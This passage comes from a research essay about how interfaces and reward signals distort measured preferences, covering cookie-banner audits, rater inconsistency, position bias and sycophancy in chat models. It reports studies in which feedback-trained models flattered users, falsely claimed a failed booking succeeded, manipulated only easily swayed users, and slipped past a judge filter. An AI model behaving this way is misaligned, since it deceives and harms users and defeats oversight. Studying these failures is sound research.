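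For PRISM, the two figures probably also come from different sets of pairs. An appendix applies the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4%. The reported average gap of 23.7 points also fits the larger pool better, because four-fifths of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points. For PluriHarms, the two rates are close, at 35.7% of pairs and 36.7% for the median rater.

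Both PRISM rates may also count some pairs as inconsistent when they aren't. Almost all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers from the chatbot, and a rater who scores different answers differently is doing what the task asks.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 candidate pairs came from just seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven, the two prompts differed in substance. For example, one prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and its partner asked what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. A large gap between the scores for two such prompts may be reasonable. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, about 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

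### A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100

The strictest test used the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. In one, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same rater scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues read all 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They classified a cautious answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as a constructed preference. One rater gave that answer 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. One artifact was a reply that only repeated the user's question, and a rater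 scored that reply 47 once and 1 another time.

The 25 cases are 57% of a small group that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, which does not mean that 57% of preference data are non-attitudes. To calculate how often raters contradict themselves on identical items, one would also need the number of identical items that they scored consistently.

The labels also depend on the researchers' judgement. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes. This result follows largely from the definition, because Ghafouri and colleagues had partly defined a non-attitude as an unstable answer to content nobody could plausibly have a preference about. They nevertheless take the result as support for their categories. They acknowledge that they can't observe what a rater was thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed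 preference can look the same.

A rater may also score the same greeting differently because they have just seen a much better or worse answer, or because they are rating the conversation as a whole. Either would make the score a poor measure of the greeting, but wouldn't mean that the rater had no preferences.

The equivalent prompts in PluriHarms provide a separate test of wording. Two of them asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, in slightly different technical terms. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. The two scores differed by more than 30 points for 24.2% of raters, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. For two prompts about finding security flaws in software, 22.2% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were nearly the same, at 48.2 and 49.3.

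In the software case, individual differences mostly cancelled out, so collecting more ratings would have given a stable average. In the reactor case they did not, and if the two prompts were equivalent, more ratings would only have confirmed the effect of the wording. But the second prompt asked how to maximise power output, which some raters may have thought was a less dangerous goal.

### Dropping the inconsistent raters

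Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, out of 100. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had about the same average.

This analysis did not use repeated items. The researchers grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

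inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied.

But two prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One rater might give 90 to everything that mentions self-harm, while another gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a request for help. The second rater has read the prompts more carefully, but she has a higher ratio and a lower average score. Discerning raters could therefore produce the same link between inconsistency and leniency that Ghafouri and colleagues found, and filtering by this ratio would remove them.

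In the simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but drawing only from the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Some close verdicts would change with any half of the raters, so only changes beyond the number expected from a random half show the effect of inconsistency.

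Even a good measure of consistency would not show that an answer is right. A rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent but useless to the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

The researchers tested whether careless raters were to blame for the inconsistency. Age, education, politics and other characteristics explained little of the difference between raters, so a developer could not use them to screen out an unreliable group in advance. The researchers also argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation, because inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

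### Weak preferences and no preference

A defender of current practice could reply that answers vary because preferences are weak. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, and the Bradley–Terry model can learn a weak preference from inconsistent choices. But they object that such a model also treats people as having weak preferences when they have none, or when their answers vary with something irrelevant, such as the wording.

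The harm from these cases depends on how people without a preference choose. Suppose 60% of raters have a preference, and three quarters of them prefer A to B. If the other 40% choose at random, A gets 65% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry gap between A and B shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62. The reward model then underestimates the preference but still scores A higher.

Now suppose B is longer, and raters without a view pick the longer answer 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. A's share falls to 53%, and the gap falls to 0.12. If the group of indifferent raters were slightly larger, B would win, even though raters with an opinion preferred A by three to one.

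Consent banners are closer to the second case. Most people who don't care about cookies click "accept", as they have many times before, and few choose at random.

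## What happens when the answer rate becomes the target

Website operators can get more people to click "accept" without understanding why people click it. They can show different banners to different visitors, keep the one that gets the most consent, and repeat the process with new variations. AI developers do something similar when they train a model on people's approval, but they change the answers people judge and keep the buttons the same.

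### Testing banners for consent

Advertisers bid more for ad space when the visitor has agreed to tracking, according to *How tech publisher Future is getting 95 percent of its audience*, a 2018 article in the trade publication Digiday. Future, which publishes TechRadar and PC Gamer, tested five versions of its consent notice over eight weeks. Consent rose from 70% to 90% when Future replaced a bar at the bottom of the page with an overlay, and to 95% after it added logos.

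Some of these gains may come from more visitors answering the notice, so they don't mean that a quarter of the visitors changed their minds about tracking. Digiday doesn't say whether the rates include people who ignored the notice, but a manager at Future thought that people had left the bar alone because it didn't look like part of the site. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, people ignored notices at the edge of the page 3.6 times as often as notices that blocked it, but those who answered accepted equally often with either kind.

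Suppliers of consent software now sell this kind of testing. CookiePro's *How to Boost Opt-In Rates with A/B Testing* advertises a tool for trying out banner designs "to maximize opt-ins". CookiePro also reports that the delivery company DHL raised its opt-in rate by 40% after testing placement, colours and wording, which could mean a rise from 50% to 70% or from 5% to 7%. consentmanager's *Turn higher consent rates into more ad revenue* describes automatic testing, in which machine learning compares the variants and sends visitors to the most successful one. These sales pages are poor evidence of how well the products work, but they show that the software is meant to increase opt-in rates.

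Automatic testing can give a website a dark pattern that nobody set out to design. If one variant hides "reject" behind a settings page, the experiments on obstruction suggest it will often win. The publisher only chooses which variants to include and what counts as success.

A publisher who runs no tests may also get a manipulative banner. *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs* examined services from five popular suppliers of consent banners and found that their default notices often broke the law.

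### How common manipulative banners are

Nouwens and colleagues collected British consent notices in September 2019 and found that only 11.8% met their minimum requirements. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, 56.2% had optional boxes already ticked, and 32.5% counted something other than a clear choice, such as scrolling or visiting the site, as consent.

The newest comparable audit is Clarke and Mehrnezhad's *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026). In May 2026 they visited websites from the UK and found notices on 1,058 of the 2,061 sites that loaded. They judged that half the notices broke British law, because 33% offered no direct way to refuse and another 17% offered one but made "accept" more prominent. They consider this a minimum because they judged only the notices' design.

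The two audits applied different rules to different kinds of websites, so the rise from 11.8% to 50% overstates the improvement in some ways and understates it in others. The share of notices that let people refuse on the first page is easier to compare.

| Audit | Date | Websites | Refusal on the first page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | September 2019 | British sites using five leading consent platforms | 12.6% |
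| Grossman and colleagues | December 2024 | EU and British sites | 60.6% |
| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | May 2026 | Global list, visited from the UK | 67% |

The third of notices that offer no direct way to refuse probably matter much more than the 17% that only highlight "accept", because in experiments hiding an option has a far larger effect than changing its colour.

A recent audit, *When the Abyss Looks Back* (Singh, Jin and Kim, 2026), is less encouraging, reporting that refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61% of the EU banners examined in 2025. That figure deserves less weight because the audit's software found no banner that placed the refusal on a second page, which is hard to reconcile with the 61%, and no highlighted "accept" buttons, which other audits often find.

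Regulators seem to have caused much of the improvement. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of websites from 30 European countries. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. The archives miss many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. One of the two fastest periods of change began just after the French authority penalised Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Countries whose regulators had published guidance also tended to have more compliant banners, although countries that care more about privacy may be more likely to have both.

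British enforcement provides more direct evidence. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO (2025), checked the country's 1,000 most visited websites. Of these, 415 passed without intervention, 564 passed only after the ICO wrote to them or, in a few cases, threatened formal action, and 21 were still failing.

Websites have also moved to methods that the rules still allow. Grossman and colleagues found pre-ticked boxes on under 2% of banners in 2024, compared with about half in studies from 2019, before the European Court of Justice ruled against such boxes. They also found that 6.3% of EU websites asked visitors to accept tracking or pay, compared with 0.7% in an earlier study. Of 1,003 EU websites that the researchers visited from both France and the United States, 115 showed a banner only to the French visitor, apparently because their owners expected checks only there. EU law covers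 those sites in both cases.

### The same buttons under different answers

Ratings can make a model worse even when the buttons are fair, because training makes highly rated answers more likely, whatever the reason for the rating. The model becomes more accurate if people approve of accurate answers, but if they also approve of answers that praise them, it becomes more sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or users' interests. Shuffling the positions of the answers doesn't help, because people can prefer the flattering answer wherever it appears.

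A banner test compares a handful of designs, while training can adjust every sentence a model writes and lead it to answer each user differently.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it happened.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

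Adding a new signal can do this even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.5 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 1.0 higher on thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the candid answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1. At the optimum with β = 0.1, a model that began with no preference between the two would write the candid answer about seven times as often as the flattering one under the first weighting, but the flattering one almost three times as often under the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

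The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and decided to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

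OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs signal, saw good test results, launched the update despite testers' reservations, and then withdrew it, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is an inference. It calls the explanation an "early assessment", says that the combined changes "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. OpenAI could test this directly by training the same model again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two, but it reports no such test. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which is plausible but equally untested.

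The favourable user test was also weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become more helpful. The expert testers were a more independent check, and OpenAI now says it will hold back a launch over concerns like theirs even when the metrics look good.

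### "Love" reactions and easily swayed users

Meta has also trained on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts whether a user will react with a "love" to a message from the Meta AI assistant. The researchers trained it on a million conversations, 100,000 of which had received that reaction. The answers it scored highly were often warm and emotional, and many were farewells. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for tone and style.

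The farewells show how a reaction can mislead a reward model. Users often gave "love" reactions to messages that ended a conversation on a good note, perhaps because they had already got what they came for. Because the reaction is attached to the goodbye, the reward model learns to give goodbyes a high score. A language model trained on that score alone could raise its score by saying goodbye sooner and more affectionately, without helping anyone.

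Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this could go. A language model played the user and rated the assistant's replies positively or negatively, so no real person was at risk. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They trained it on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

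Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy sessions, the assistant learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear that. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the simulated user couldn't see the error and gave a better rating.

In another version of the therapy sessions, the researchers made only some users easy to sway. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Treating the two groups differently let it win extra approval from the 2% without losing any from the others. A developer who read a random sample of its conversations would mostly find good advice.

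The researchers tried to reduce the manipulation by adding safety examples to the training. This barely helped, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, and each vulnerable user's description hinted that the person was gullible or dependent. The experiment therefore shows what training can produce when some feedback rewards manipulation. It can't show how often real users give such feedback, or whether a model could identify those users from subtler hints.

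Later work suggests that current models react to who the user seems to be. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to invite undue agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The profiles were synthetic, and the researchers did not train the models to exploit them.

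### How much people reward agreement

The loop produces sycophancy only if people rate agreeable answers more highly, and earlier researchers found that they do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an analysis of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

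But agreement is often the right response, since the user may be correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore used an AI grader to label whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. They compared HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers imagined they had written the request, with Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by members of the public, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

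| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is small, and in most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment the two answers were equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong on a moral question, as they should. In Chatbot Arena, they favoured it more when the user was wrong on a moral question. The datasets contain different conversations and people, so it isn't clear how much of this contrast comes from how people were asked to judge the answers.

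Training could amplify even this small preference. In Chatbot Arena, people chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, training at β = 0.1 would turn that preference into odds of about 37 to 1 in favour of the more agreeable one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a bias towards agreement in the preference data can grow as training optimises the reward more strongly.

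*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found much less amplification in practice. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models, using the copies that developers had released after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after the later preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

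Given these results, human ratings are unlikely to be the main source of sycophancy in every model. But three of the four increases were in one family, OLMo 3, which suggests that the effect depends on which preference data is used. The developers also used fixed datasets, so the study doesn't test what happened with GPT-4o, where OpenAI added ratings from its own users. Other models now write many of the example answers used in training, so an older model could learn sycophancy from ratings and pass it on to a new model through those examples.

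Replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one whose judge was told to downplay those values. The researchers had picked values they expected to have this effect, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

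### Length and formatting in public votes

People also reward features that have nothing to do with agreement. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, readers gave longer answers higher scores. The same tendency matters on Arena (formerly LMArena) because AI companies use its public ranking to advertise their models. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, a tie or "both bad". A company could climb the ranking by making its model write longer answers with more headings, lists and bold text.

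The platform tries to remove these effects with a method it calls style control. The method adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + c × (s_A − s_B))))

Here s measures a feature of the answer, such as its length, and c is the weight voters give that feature. Each feature has its own term. Because the length of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt, the calculation can compare votes between the same two models when one wrote much more with votes when they wrote about the same amount. It estimates c from all the votes and ranks the models by r alone.

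Suppose model X beats model Y in 65% of votes, a gap of 0.62 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If X usually writes longer answers and the extra length accounts for 0.40 of that gap, 0.22 remains. X should then win about 55% of votes between answers of equal length.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, which include counts of length and formatting for use in style control. It reports that the weights on style stayed fairly stable over time. Voters therefore didn't learn to discount long or heavily formatted answers, but this could be either because they were still biased by style or because they actually like such answers.

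Style control adjusts for features such as word count and headings, so it can penalize a longer answer that won because it included a step the shorter one left out. It also doesn't detect flattery, so a model that gains votes by praising the user keeps most of that advantage.

### Wanting an answer and being swayed by it

Perhaps people do like agreeable or longer answers, and a developer that corrects for this is replacing their taste with its own. Someone who has just lost a job may want comfort more than criticism, and a student may want every step written out. Developers can't tell from the ratings alone, because someone who wants praise and someone misled by it give the same rating.

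An experiment could test whether raters favour agreeable answers because they are mistaken about the facts or because they want agreement. Before voting, a random half of the raters would read a short, accurate note on whether the user's claim is true. If the agreeable answer loses its advantage among those raters, the others had favoured it because they were mistaken. If it keeps its advantage, at least some people want agreement even when they know the user is wrong.

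To test whether raters favor length itself, researchers could take one answer and write two longer versions, one that adds useful detail and one that adds no information. Raters who prefer only the detailed version to the original want the information. If they also prefer the padded version, its appearance has probably swayed them, though some may find a slower explanation easier to follow. Asking raters to solve a problem using the answers would help tell these cases apart.

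Choices that people make in advance are also informative. OpenAI has said that it plans to let users choose among several default personalities. A user who picks a warm one expresses a preference about the assistant in general, before seeing any particular compliment. Another check would be to ask people again later, when the effect of a compliment has worn off.

Some users reject flattery once they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied online discussions of ChatGPT and found people who had stopped conversing with it because of its flattery and used it only for practical tasks. People who post about sycophancy are probably more bothered by it than most, so these discussions don't show what the typical user would think.

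Some people would probably still choose the agreeable answer after reading that it was wrong. Their preference would be informed, and a developer would have to decide whether to satisfy it. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so a high rating would not be enough reason for the company to do so.

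## Inferring a preference from choices that the interface has shifted

If similar people give different answers on two screens, then on at least one screen some people's answers don't match what they want. A researcher can still learn something about their preferences by comparing the two answer rates, but how much depends on what the researcher assumes about the people whose answers depend on the screen.

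Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out the arithmetic for choices between two options. They imagine a company that wants to use its customers' data. 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% give it when they have to opt out. The question is how many customers actually want to share their data.

### People who would answer the same way on both screens

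Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two consent banners at random. A share Y1 of visitors accept when the banner favours acceptance, and a share Y0 accept when it favours refusal. Because assignment is random, the two groups should want the same things on average, so the gap between Y1 and Y0 comes from the banners.

Now assume that neither banner pushes anyone the wrong way, which Goldin and Reck call frame monotonicity. Nobody refuses on the banner that favours acceptance but accepts on the other one. Anyone who accepts despite a banner that favours refusal would then accept on both, and anyone who refuses despite a banner that favours acceptance would refuse on both. Visitors therefore fall into three groups:

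- A share Y0 would always accept.
- A share 1 − Y1 would never accept.
- The remaining Y1 − Y0 would follow whichever banner they saw.

In the data-sharing example, these groups are 40%, 35% and 25% of customers. The company sees each customer make only one choice, so it can't tell which group most customers belong to, but it can work out how large the groups are.

Goldin and Reck also assume that people who would choose the same option on both screens want that option. Among these consistent people, the share who want to accept is:

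accepting share among consistent people = Y0 / (Y0 + 1 − Y1)

For the data-sharing example, this gives 0.40 / 0.75, or 53%. The formula leaves out the customers who follow the screen. Anywhere from none to all of them may want to share their data, so the percentage of all customers who want to is between Y0 (40%) and Y1 (65%).

### Hidden options and button order

The banner experiment by Farronato and colleagues provides real figures for this calculation. The table uses data from the assigned websites and counts every response other than "accept all" as non-acceptance, including closing the banner and accepting only some purposes.

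| | Hiding "reject" or "accept" | Putting "accept" or "reject" on top |
|---|---|---|
| Accept when the banner favours acceptance (Y1) | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Accept when the banner favours refusal (Y0) | 18.6% | 65.3% |
| Consistent people | 45% | 98% |
| Accepting share among consistent people | 41% | 66% |
| Range for everyone | 19–73% | 65–67% |

The estimates come from the same participants and websites, but one suggests that 41% want to accept cookies and the other that 66% do. They don't strictly contradict each other, because the first covers fewer than half of the participants and the second covers almost all of them. In ordinary browsing, the same calculations give 35% and 64%.

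The narrow range for button order is less informative than it looks. Moving the buttons changed the acceptance rate very little, so the calculation classes almost everyone as consistent and treats their choices as their preferences. But comparing two screens can correct only for influences that differ between them, so the method counts anyone who clicks "accept" out of habit, wherever the button is, as wanting cookies.

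### Why hidden options strain the method

An extra click takes time and effort. Goldin and Reck allow a frame to make one option harder to choose, as long as the effort doesn't change which outcome the person would rather end up with. But if the question is whether a visitor's preference for refusing is worth the extra time, then an immediate refusal and a delayed one are different options, and the two banners differ in more than their framing.

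People who choose consistently may also have unusual preferences. On the neutral banner, 65% of responses were acceptances. Suppose those responses reflected what people wanted. People who always accept make up 18.6 of the 65 percentage points, so the other 46.4 must come from people who follow the banner. These followers are 54.7% of everyone, so 85% of them would want to accept, compared with 41% of the consistent people.

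One likely reason for this difference is that people who are relaxed about cookies don't care enough to open a settings page to accept them. Another is that closing the banner counted as not accepting, so participants without a "reject" button could still avoid accepting by clicking the X, while those without an "accept" button had no similar shortcut. Many participants, though, were wrong about what closing the banner did.

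Goldin and Reck faced the same problem with pension data from a large American company. In 1998, the company began enrolling new employees automatically instead of waiting for them to sign up, and participation rose from 49.1% to 85.9%. The formula implies that 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either rule, and that 77.7% of those employees wanted the pension. But groups of employees who were more consistent were also more likely to want the pension, which suggests that the employees who followed the default were less likely to want it.

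Goldin and Reck needed a further assumption to estimate what those employees wanted. If the employees had the same preferences as consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, 70.9% of them wanted the pension. If people followed the default because the decision mattered little to them, the estimate under a different model is 56.1%. For all employees, the estimates are 75.0% and 69.2% respectively. A majority wanted the pension either way, so the company doesn't need to worry much about which assumption is used, but the choice matters a great deal for the hidden cookie options, where the possible range is 19% to 73%.

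### People who react against the screen

Some people may respond to a frame in the opposite direction from everyone else. For example, a visitor might refuse because a prominent "accept" button seems suspicious. The formula wrongly classes such people as consistent. With random assignment, it counts equal numbers of them as always accepting and never accepting, which pulls the estimate towards 50%.

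If 10% of Farronato's participants reacted against the button order, people who always accept would be 55.3% of the total instead of 65.3%, and people who never accept would be 23.0% instead of 33.0%. Among consistent people, the share who accept would be 71% instead of 66%.

The range for everyone widens much more. If any number of people might react the wrong way, the button-order data are consistent with anywhere from 32% to 100% of people wanting to accept. Acceptance rates of 67% and 65% could mean that button order influences hardly anyone, or that it influences many people in opposite directions. At the low extreme, about two-thirds of people accept under each layout although only a third want to. This seems unlikely for two ordinary buttons, but the acceptance rates alone can't rule it out.

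### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

For paired comparisons of AI answers, a developer can add the effect of position to the Bradley–Terry model. If b is the advantage of being shown first, the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + b))) when A is first

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − b))) when A is second

A negative b means that raters favour the second answer. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) borrows the name "home advantage" for this term from sport, where the same adjustment can represent the benefit of playing at home. It compares two remedies for position bias in AI judges: fitting the term, or asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

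Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's and b is also 1. A wins 88% of comparisons when it is first and 50% when it is second. If the developer shuffles the order, A wins 69% overall, compared with 73% if position had no effect. A standard Bradley–Terry model fitted to the shuffled votes would estimate a gap of 0.80 instead of 1. The table shows what happens as b grows while the true gap stays at 1.

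| Position effect b | A wins when first | A wins when second | A wins after shuffling | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 1.8 | 94% | 31% | 63% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% | 0.20 |

The better answer still wins in every row, but the estimated gap shrinks as the position effect grows.

The third row has about the same position effect as Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues recorded which model's suggestion was on top, but they fitted their ranking model without an intercept, the term that would have measured the advantage of being on top.

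Shuffling also distorts some gaps more than others. Say three answers have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the position bias b is 1.8. After shuffling, the votes imply a gap of 0.52 between neighbouring answers, so the gap between the best and the worst should be about 1.03, but the votes imply 1.17. No single set of scores fits all three comparisons. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general when position matters.

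They recommend estimating b instead. This is easy if raters see a pair in both orders. If the gap and b are both 1, the log-odds that A wins are 2 when A is first and 0 when it is second. Half the sum of these log-odds is the gap, and half their difference is b.

Bias toward the left side can sometimes be estimated without showing each pair in both orders. If raters compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, always with the first-named answer on the left, the three gaps in score cancel out and the three log-odds add up to 3b, where b is the bias toward the left. But if a developer tests a new model against an old one and always puts the new model on the left, the developer can't tell from any number of votes whether raters liked the new model or the left side.

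Cai and colleagues give each AI judge its own position term, but they include none in their model of the human judgements. Any order effect in the human votes would end up in the scores they use as the standard for the AI judges. Randomising the order would limit the harm to shrinkage of the kind shown in the table.

### Three estimates from the same votes

Using a position term means assuming that everyone weighs both answers and gives the first one a bonus. Goldin and Reck's method allows for some people who choose the first answer regardless of what it says. The two approaches can give different results from the same votes.

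In the imagined coding assistant, again, 72% of users always take the top suggestion, while the other 28% compare the two and prefer model X by 70 to 30. X wins 91.6% of votes when it is on top and 19.6% when it is on the bottom. If the order is shuffled, X wins 56% overall. A Bradley–Terry model with a position term would put the preference for X at 62%. Goldin and Reck's formula uses only the votes for the bottom suggestion, which are 19.6% when that is X and 8.4% when it is the other model. It gives 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.084), or 70%, which is the true figure among the users who compared the suggestions.

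The formula works best here because the example matches its assumptions. In the earlier example, with a gap of 1 and b at 1, it would put A's share at 81%, although only 73% would choose A if position had no effect. The formula leaves out the people whom position can sway, and in that example they are the people who find the two answers close.

A developer could find out which model fits better by occasionally putting a plainly broken suggestion on top. If a fixed share of users take the top suggestion without looking at the other, most of them will still accept the broken one. If users compare both and moderately favor the top one, nearly all will choose the working suggestion below it.

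### Length and flattery travel with the answer

Shuffling works because an answer can be on the left for one rater and on the right for another. Its length stays the same wherever it appears. If raters favour length, the gap that shuffling recovers is the difference in quality plus the effect of length:

recovered gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

Suppose A deserves a score 1 higher than B, but B's extra length adds 1.2 to its score. Even after a perfect correction for position, B will lead by 0.2 and win about 55% of votes. The developer would get the same result from a million more votes collected in random order, and flattery poses the same problem as length.

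AI judges show both kinds of effect. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) reports that the judges it tested chose the first answer 61–66% of the time, and that 30–36% of their clear verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The judges also preferred longer answers, and averaging the two orders would not remove that preference. Among answers that a judge had scored almost equally, the preference for the longer one ranged from 55% for one family of judges to 81% for another model, where 50% would mean no preference.

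Arena's style control can estimate c, but it can't establish whether length is a distraction or something people value. Goldin and Reck rule out this ambiguity by defining a frame as something that doesn't affect what a person prefers. They give the example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. Nobody would correct for the season to find out which she really wants. Before correcting for length, a developer has to decide whether it is more like the season, which affects what people prefer, or the position of a button, which affects only what they choose.

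### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why more data can't settle such questions. An observer sees only a person's actions, which they model as the result of a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes.

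Any set of wants can fit any behaviour if the observer is free to assume anything about how a person turns wants into actions. A visitor might accept cookies when "reject" is behind an extra click and refuse them when both buttons are visible. She may want to refuse but give up easily. She may want to accept but press "reject" by mistake when she sees it. Or she may care only about saving time and have no view on cookies. Watching her on a thousand more websites wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever she does. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

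Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. Some of the simplest explanations are useless. One is that the person wants nothing and just acts as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake. An explanation that most people would find reasonable has to describe particular biases and how strong they are, which makes it longer.

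We can't even tell a person's goals from their opposites by looking for the simplest explanation of her choices. For every explanation in which she pursues her goals with some skill, another of about the same length says she has the opposite goals and is equally skilled at defeating them.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and think he has the better hand. Her action is the same even though the goals are opposite. Seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer assumes she acts sensibly on what she knows.

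Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless explanations are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the reasonable explanations are more complex. Their result doesn't mean that preferences are unknowable. People constantly judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour alone.

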